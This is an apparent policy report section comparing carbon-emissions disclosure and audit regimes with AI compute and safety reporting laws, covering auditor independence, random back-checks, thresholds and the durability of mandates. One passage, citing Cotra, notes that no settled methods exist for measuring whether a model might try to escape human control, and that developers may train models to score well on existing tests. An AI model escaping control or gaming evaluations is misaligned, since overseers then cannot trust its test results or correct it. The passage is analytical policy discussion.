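Several proposals from 2026 would make these checks more regular. In January the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The levels would let readers see that METR's October review of a document was a very different exercise from its eleven weeks on site. Like limited and reasonable assurance, though, they describe how thoroughly an auditor checked, not who chose the auditor.

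The FRONTIER Act would address part of that problem by licensing verification organisations. The regulator could revoke the licence of one that did poor work, much as an accreditation body can suspend a verifier in the EU ETS. But the developer would still choose among the licensed firms, so it could look for the most lenient. Gujarat's auditors also needed a government certificate, but they had little reason to fear losing it because nobody checked their readings.

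Amodei wants evaluators inside every frontier company. In September he proposed that the companies commit to this, and in November he included it in a plan for legislation. A law could prevent companies from removing their evaluators, which Anthropic can do under its voluntary arrangement.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify what they claim. The law's provisions for verification are less complete than those for company-designed practices, so the state will need more people who can verify companies' claims.

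Few people have the expertise to audit AI developers. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job with the company, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives developers' risk summaries. Independence rules as strict as those for accountants could exclude a large share of the people who understand the subject, so in the short run disclosure and second reviewers may be more realistic than a ban on conflicts of interest.

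Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature, because developers don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a developer may have trained its model to do well on the tests that exist.

This objection has less force against compute figures. Two competent auditors could separately check the claim "We trained this model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, counted under the EU guidelines" and mostly agree. The claim "The risk from this model is low" is more like an offset credit, because assessing it depends on a long chain of judgements. Capability scores fall in between. An auditor can rerun a test with the same settings, but can't rule out that someone could get a higher score with better ones.

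### Which safeguards to copy

Back-checks have the best support. They were part of the Gujarat package, there is some separate evidence that they changed auditors' behaviour, and China's inspectors uncovered false reports in a similar way. They also suit compute, because a second auditor can repeat the calculation from the same logs. Gujarat's 20% rate wouldn't transfer directly, since there are only a handful of frontier training runs each year. A regulator could instead recheck every reported total and randomly sample the job records behind it.

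Suppose a developer has wrongly labelled 10% of its chip-hours as work that doesn't count towards a model. If a checker draws 30 chip-hours at random from the log and looks up the job that each belongs to, the chance of hitting at least one mislabelled job is:

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

Randomly sampling chip-hours works better than sampling jobs, because a huge training run might be one job among thousands. A random sample of 30 out of 1,000 jobs would have only a 3% chance of including it. The method relies on a complete log and a checker who can recognise a mislabelled job. A regulator needs outside data, such as cloud providers' records, to find chips that aren't in the log.

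Random assignment is harder to copy because only a few organisations could audit a frontier developer, whereas the Gujarat researchers had 42 audit firms to draw on in the first year. But much of the benefit probably comes from taking the choice of auditor away from the company, and a regulator could do that by rotating a panel of three or four auditors between developers. The regulator should also decide what the auditors check, so that no developer can cancel an awkward part of the audit halfway through.

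Central payment complements assignment, because a company that can't choose its auditor might still reward a friendly one. Verra objects that complex audits can't have a standard price, and AI audits would vary at least as much as audits of offset projects. But a central fund could pay by the hour instead of by the audit. The amounts would be small for companies of this size. METR's project at Anthropic, for example, took roughly half a person-year. New York already plans to charge large developers for the cost of its new AI office, and it could collect a levy for auditors in the same way. The fund would also have to pay for auditors' use of the models, which developers now provide for free.

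There is good evidence for central payment and assignment of auditors as part of a package, but the evidence for either alone is weak, and no experiment supports copying only the cheapest part. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A central fund does little if the plant can still choose its auditor, and a well-paid auditor whom nobody checks can take a bribe.

Liability has the least direct support of the four. Gujarat's auditors faced decertification throughout for filing false reports, and many filed them anyway. A penalty's deterrent effect depends on the chance of being caught. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. If the chance of detection were one in ten, the expected fine would be at most $100,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. Making the auditor liable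 too could help, since an audit firm is much smaller and depends on its licence. But without back-checks, a regulator would rarely know when to impose the penalty.

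## Whether mandatory reporting changes conduct, and whether it lasts

Accurate, well-audited reports do not necessarily change how companies behave. In Gujarat, plants reduced their pollution after the audits improved, but the regulator could shut off a plant's water or electricity. Most carbon disclosure rules carry no such threat, so economists have tested whether having to publish emissions is enough to make companies reduce them.

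These studies compare companies that a rule covers with similar companies that it doesn't. If emissions fall by 12% at the covered companies after the rule begins and by 4% at the others, the researchers credit the rule with a cut of about 8%. They have to assume that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the rule.

### What happened to emissions

Since October 2013, UK companies listed on a major stock exchange have had to disclose their Scope 1 and 2 emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared these companies with listed companies in other western European countries between 2009 and 2018. The UK companies cut their direct emissions by about 8% relative to the others, and their gross profit margins did not change significantly.

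The figures came from reports that plants had already filed and had verified under the EU ETS, so a company couldn't produce the fall by changing how it counted. They were also already public, but before 2013, anyone who wanted a company's total had to find each of its plants in the EU's register and add up their emissions. The rule mostly put that total where more people would see it, so a cut of 8% is surprisingly large.

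The study can't rule out that companies moved emissions to plants outside Europe. UK power producers also faced extra charges on their emissions in those years, which could explain some of the fall in that sector. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated that the same law cut emissions by about 16%, but they relied on companies' voluntary reports and outside estimates instead of verified plant data.

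The US register allows a test that the UK rule doesn't, because US plants began measuring their emissions in 2010 but the EPA didn't publish the figures until January 2012. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, compared US industrial sites with Canadian ones, which had been disclosing emissions since 2004. After publication, the US sites cut their emissions by 7.9% relative to the Canadian sites. Tomar found no significant cut while only the EPA could see the figures, but this finding is less certain because he had to estimate the US sites' emissions before the register existed.

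The sites don't seem to have cut emissions by moving production abroad. The cuts were concentrated in industries that can't easily relocate, such as cement, and the owners' capital spending rose.

Tomar left out power stations. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, compared power stations in the register from 2004 to 2018 with stations that were exempt, mostly because they emitted less than 25,000 tonnes a year. Covered stations cut their CO2 per megawatt-hour by about 7% relative to exempt ones. NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), a summary of the study, describes this as a fall in emissions, but a station that emits 7% less per megawatt-hour and generates 10% more electricity emits more in total.

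| Study | Compared with | Measure | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downar and colleagues | Listed companies elsewhere in western Europe | Total direct emissions | −8% |
| Tomar | Canadian industrial sites | Total emissions of each site | −7.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | Exempt US power stations | CO2 per megawatt-hour | −7% |

The power station result is the weakest of these. Natural gas became cheap during the period, which gave coal stations a reason to switch fuels regardless of the register, and large stations may have found switching easier than small ones. Yang and colleagues concede that they can't conclusively rule out such explanations. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues studied whole companies in the US register and found that their emissions fell relative to output or sales, but their total emissions did not fall more than other companies' did.

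Taken together, the studies make it likely that publication led to modest cuts, though they disagree about whether those cuts reached company totals.

### Why companies responded

Tomar's explanation is that managers used the register to compare their sites with competitors'. Sites that emitted more per unit of output than their peers later made larger cuts. This pattern appeared only when Tomar calculated the gap from figures that were public at the time, so inefficient sites probably weren't just catching up on their own. The spread of emissions within each industry also narrowed by 20–31%.

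The cuts were larger in states whose senators favoured action on climate change, which suggests that companies were preparing for stricter laws or hoping to avoid them.

Studies conflict on whether investor pressure leads companies to cut emissions. Yang and colleagues found that covered power stations cut their emission rates by about 11% more if their owners belonged to the S&P 500, an index of large listed US companies, which they attribute to shareholder pressure. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. When the EPA proposed the register, it received 766 letters about reporting emissions from burning fuel, and none came from investors. The two studies cover different industries, so both could be right.

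The US sites did not start cutting emissions in 2010, when they had to start measuring them. This is evidence against the simpler theory that measurement alone leads to cuts because managers pay attention to whatever they have to measure.

### Which of these pressures could work on AI developers

Comparison with competitors could change conduct among a handful of AI developers, but compute figures might have the wrong effect by encouraging them to train more powerful models. A cement maker that learns its rival emits less has a reason to cut its own emissions. A developer that learns its rival used three times as much compute may decide it needs a bigger training run. If the rival used a third as much, the developer may look for the more efficient method and then use all its chips to train a stronger model.

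Comparing safety results would be more useful. If every developer published how often its model helped with dangerous biology questions on the same test, everyone, including the worst performer, would know which developer was behind. This depends on a common test, which none of the current AI laws requires. The sites in Tomar's study could also learn from thousands of others, often with figures for individual boilers and furnaces. Competitors can learn much less from an AI transparency report that describes a company's approach in general terms.

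Investor pressure is less reliable. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK result as evidence that mandatory disclosure can change behaviour, but also notes that several developers of the most capable models aren't publicly listed. Private investors can still pressure a company, but they can usually ask for information without a disclosure law. Investors who want faster progress may also welcome a large compute figure.

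Among the large listed companies that Saeri and colleagues studied, 85% of those developing general-purpose AI publicly acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. If a rule lets companies choose which risks to discuss, investors may therefore learn little about the ones that concern AI regulators most.

Having to report compute is also unlikely to draw managers' attention to it, because AI developers already track it closely. But if a law makes a company run a capability test it would otherwise have skipped, managers may learn something that changes their plans. The prospect of stricter legislation is probably the pressure that transfers most easily from carbon to AI, since Congress is considering several AI bills and developers want to influence them.

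Tomar's result on confidential reporting looks discouraging for the EU AI Act, under which compute figures go to the regulator and not to the public. However, large multinationals also have to give tax authorities confidential reports on their revenue, profits and taxes in each country, and Hugger (2019) found that these reports raised the companies' effective tax rates by about one percentage point, although total tax payments did not rise. A tax authority can use a report to decide whom to audit, while the EPA had no power under the register to make anyone cut emissions. The European Commission's position is closer to a tax authority's, because a compute figure can trigger further duties for a provider, and the Commission can fine providers that ignore them.

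Nobody can yet properly test whether mandatory reporting changes AI developers' conduct, because the European Commission has had the power to fine them for only a few months. Researchers would also struggle to find a comparison group, because most of the largest developers sell in Europe and the rules would cover them.

### Moving emissions outside the rule

Yang and colleagues also looked at companies that owned both covered and exempt power stations. The covered stations became cleaner, but emission rates at the same companies' exempt stations rose by 25–56% relative to rates at companies with no covered stations. The researchers found no significant change across each company's stations as a whole, and concluded that companies had shifted emissions to stations that fewer people would look at.

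The shift to exempt stations may be real, but it probably added fewer tonnes than the cuts saved. A 7% cut at a station emitting 1 million tonnes saves 70,000 tonnes if output stays the same. An exempt station emitting 16,000 tonnes would reach the 25,000-tonne threshold after a 56% increase, which adds only 9,000 tonnes. A company would need about eight such stations to offset the saving, and the average company in the study owned between one and two exempt stations. The company-wide result is also imprecise, because 93% of the observations came from companies with at least one covered station, leaving few others for comparison.

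Companies have a stronger reason to move emissions elsewhere when they must pay for them. California began capping emissions from large plants and requiring allowances in 2013. *Real Effects of Climate Policy* (Bartram, Hou and Kim, 2021) followed 2,806 plants owned by 511 listed companies from 2010 to 2015. Companies that had trouble raising money cut emissions at their Californian plants by 33% relative to their plants elsewhere. But they increased emissions in other states by 29% relative to companies with no Californian plants, mostly at similar plants with spare capacity. Their total emissions rose by as much as 21%. Companies with easy access to money did not significantly change their emissions in California or in other states.

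That study is about a carbon price, so it doesn't show that a disclosure rule would cause a shift of the same size. It does suggest that the richest AI developers would have less reason than smaller ones to rearrange their work to avoid a modest compliance cost.

A developer couldn't avoid the EU AI Act by training a model in another country and selling it in Europe. Shifting work into an exempt activity, such as training a teacher model, would be more effective. The consequences could also be worse than for power stations. An exempt power station is small by definition, which limits its emissions, but a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP may be as capable as one that used several times as much compute a year earlier.

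### Staying just below a threshold

Only multinationals above a certain revenue have to file the tax reports. *Regulatory avoidance responses to private Country-by-Country Reporting* (Hugger, 2024) found that more companies had revenue just below that threshold after the rule began. The effect was stronger among private companies and those that had avoided tax more aggressively. An earlier test by another researcher found nothing significant, possibly because it looked at too wide a range around the threshold.

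A company that reports a figure below a threshold may have changed its business or only its report. The Institut des politiques publiques' *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees* examines French companies, which take on extra legal duties once they have 50 staff. It finds that a significant share deliberately under-report their staff numbers, and that whether they comply with the duties depends more on the number they declare than on how many people they employ. To stay below a compute threshold, a developer could likewise train a slightly smaller model, or train the same model and assume lower hardware utilisation when estimating the compute used.

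Thresholds can also make a whole industry appear to improve. Massachusetts requires companies to report releases of a toxic chemical only if they use more than a set amount of it. Bennear (2008) calculated in *What do we really know?* that up to 40% of the apparent fall in releases may have come from facilities that no longer had to report. If total reported AI compute fell after a new rule, a regulator would need to check whether developers had trained less or some no longer had to report.

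No comparable study of models near the 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP thresholds seems to exist. One would be hard to do because few models come close to either threshold and most leading developers don't publish their compute. A researcher could look for an unusual number of models between about 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP after August 2025, when the EU duties began, but would need figures that only the developers have. The Commission couldn't get these figures from its notifications, since developers don't have to notify it of models below the threshold.

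As a partial remedy, the US register requires a site that falls below 25,000 tonnes to keep reporting until it has stayed there for five years, or below 15,000 tonnes for three. An AI law could likewise require a developer that has crossed a threshold to report the compute for its next few models, whatever their size. That wouldn't catch a developer that had always stayed just below the threshold.

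### What became of the carbon mandates

The broadest US rule never took effect. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule requiring large listed companies to disclose their Scope 1 and 2 emissions if these were material. Supporters said investors needed consistent figures to judge financial risks. Opponents said the SEC was making climate policy without authority from Congress, and at great cost to companies. The SEC suspended the rule a month later while courts considered legal challenges to it. In March 2025, under new leadership, the SEC voted to stop defending the rule, and that September the appeals court put the case on hold.

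The EU kept its sustainability reporting directive but exempted most of the about 50,000 companies it was meant to cover. Only companies with at least 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover now have to report, which cuts the number of companies covered by 85–90%, according to Board Agenda's *Sustainability reporting law may spur voluntary action* (2026). The European Commission argued that lighter reporting would help European companies compete, while critics said investors would lose data they had been promised. Andreas Rasche, a business school professor, estimates that between 12,800 and 17,971 of the exempted companies might follow the rules anyway.

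An earlier EU reporting directive was in force for years but had little effect on companies that didn't already want to report. In ResponseSource's *Mandating company reporting won't enhance transparency, finds research*, Michael Erkens, one of the researchers behind that finding, blames the directive's flexibility and weak enforcement. Enforcement can't fully explain the difference from the US register, since Tomar notes that the EPA had never taken enforcement action over it. But the register specified exactly what each industry had to calculate. California's AI law is closer to the EU directive in this respect, because it lets developers choose their own tests and risk thresholds.

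The US register ran for 15 years before the EPA proposed in September 2025 to end most of it. The repeal was still a proposal in July 2026, according to *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data* (2026) by EDGI, a group that monitors US environmental data. The South Carolina Attorney General supported the repeal in a joint letter with other states, arguing that the register goes beyond what the Clean Air Act allows and that nobody has shown it to be necessary. Furchtgott-Roth, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that Congress had not identified a use for the data outside its programme for oil and gas methane. She calculated that the EPA's estimate of $303 million in compliance costs works out at less than $25,000 per response.

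Defenders point out that people outside the EPA use the figures. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *GHG Reporting Rule Proposal* (2025) says that states and companies rely on uniform reporting from every site in an industry, which voluntary schemes don't ensure. *Comments on EPA GHGRP Reconsideration* (2025), from the climate policy think tank C2ES, adds that foreign buyers increasingly want verified emissions data from US exporters.

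California has meanwhile gone ahead with Senate Bill 253, which covers companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state. Its author, Scott Wiener, who also wrote the state's AI law, SB 53, argued that the public should be able to see and compare large companies' emissions. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued, claiming that the law violates their members' freedom of speech by forcing them to make statements about a controversial subject. In November 2025 an appeals court blocked a related law on climate risk reports but let SB 253 proceed. The state's air regulator set 10 August 2026 as the deadline for the first Scope 1 and 2 reports, with Scope 3 to follow from 2027.

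### Why some rules lasted

| Rule | Payment attached | Who reports | Intended user | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ETS | Allowances | Large plants | Regulators who collect allowances | Running since 2005 |
| UK annual reports | None | Listed companies at first | Investors | Extended to large private companies in 2019 |
| US register | None for most sites | About 8,000 sites and suppliers | Authors of future climate policy | EPA proposed ending most of it |
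| EU directive | None | About 50,000 companies planned | Investors and the public | Cut by 85–90% |
| SEC rule | None | Large listed companies | Investors | Never took effect |
| SB 253 | None | Companies above $1 billion in revenue | Investors and the public | First reports due in August 2026 |

The EU could not abolish emissions reports in the EU ETS without abolishing or redesigning the market too. The US register was meant to prepare for a similar system or for emission limits, but Congress never passed a national carbon price, so the register lost its main intended use.

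The parts of the register tied to money have been harder to remove. Companies that claim a federal tax credit for storing captured CO2 use the register to verify the amount stored, so the states that support repeal asked the EPA and the Treasury to find another way to check the claims. Congress also ordered a charge on methane from oil and gas, and the EPA proposed to suspend that industry's reports until the charge begins rather than end them. But Congress had already postponed the charge to 2034, so tying a report to a payment doesn't protect the report if the payment is delayed.

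Reporting requirements may also be more likely to last if they cover few companies. When the EU reduced the burden of its directive, it kept the requirements for the largest companies and exempted the rest. It did something similar with the AI Act in 2026, postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which affect many kinds of business, but beginning to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on schedule.

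Neither feature fully explains which rules last. The UK rule has expanded even though it has no payment attached. The SEC rule failed despite having a clear user and a fairly narrow set of reporters. Both the SEC and the EPA changed course after the 2024 election, and both had relied on general powers that opponents said didn't cover climate reporting. With only six rules to compare, nobody can separate the effect of design from the effect of politics.

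### How the AI laws compare

AI laws cover far fewer companies than any of these carbon rules. This makes them cheap to run, and most businesses have no direct reason to oppose them.

None of the AI laws ties payments to the amount of compute reported. New York's charge on large developers only funds the regulator. A market in compute permits would give governments more reason to keep collecting the figures, but developers would also have more reason to understate them.

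The laws differ most in whether anyone needs the information. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission uses a compute estimate to decide whether a model has extra duties. California's emergency services office receives summaries of internal risk assessments, but the law doesn't tie any particular decision to them. It isn't yet clear who will rely on the published frameworks and transparency reports. If insurers or large customers began to require these reports, those companies could defend the reporting rules, as exporters' customers might defend the US register.

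How long a reporting requirement lasts also depends on its legal basis. The Commerce Department's plan for quarterly reports lapsed with the executive order behind it. The EU and state requirements are in legislation, which takes longer to undo, but Congress could override much of the state legislation by passing the FRONTIER Act.
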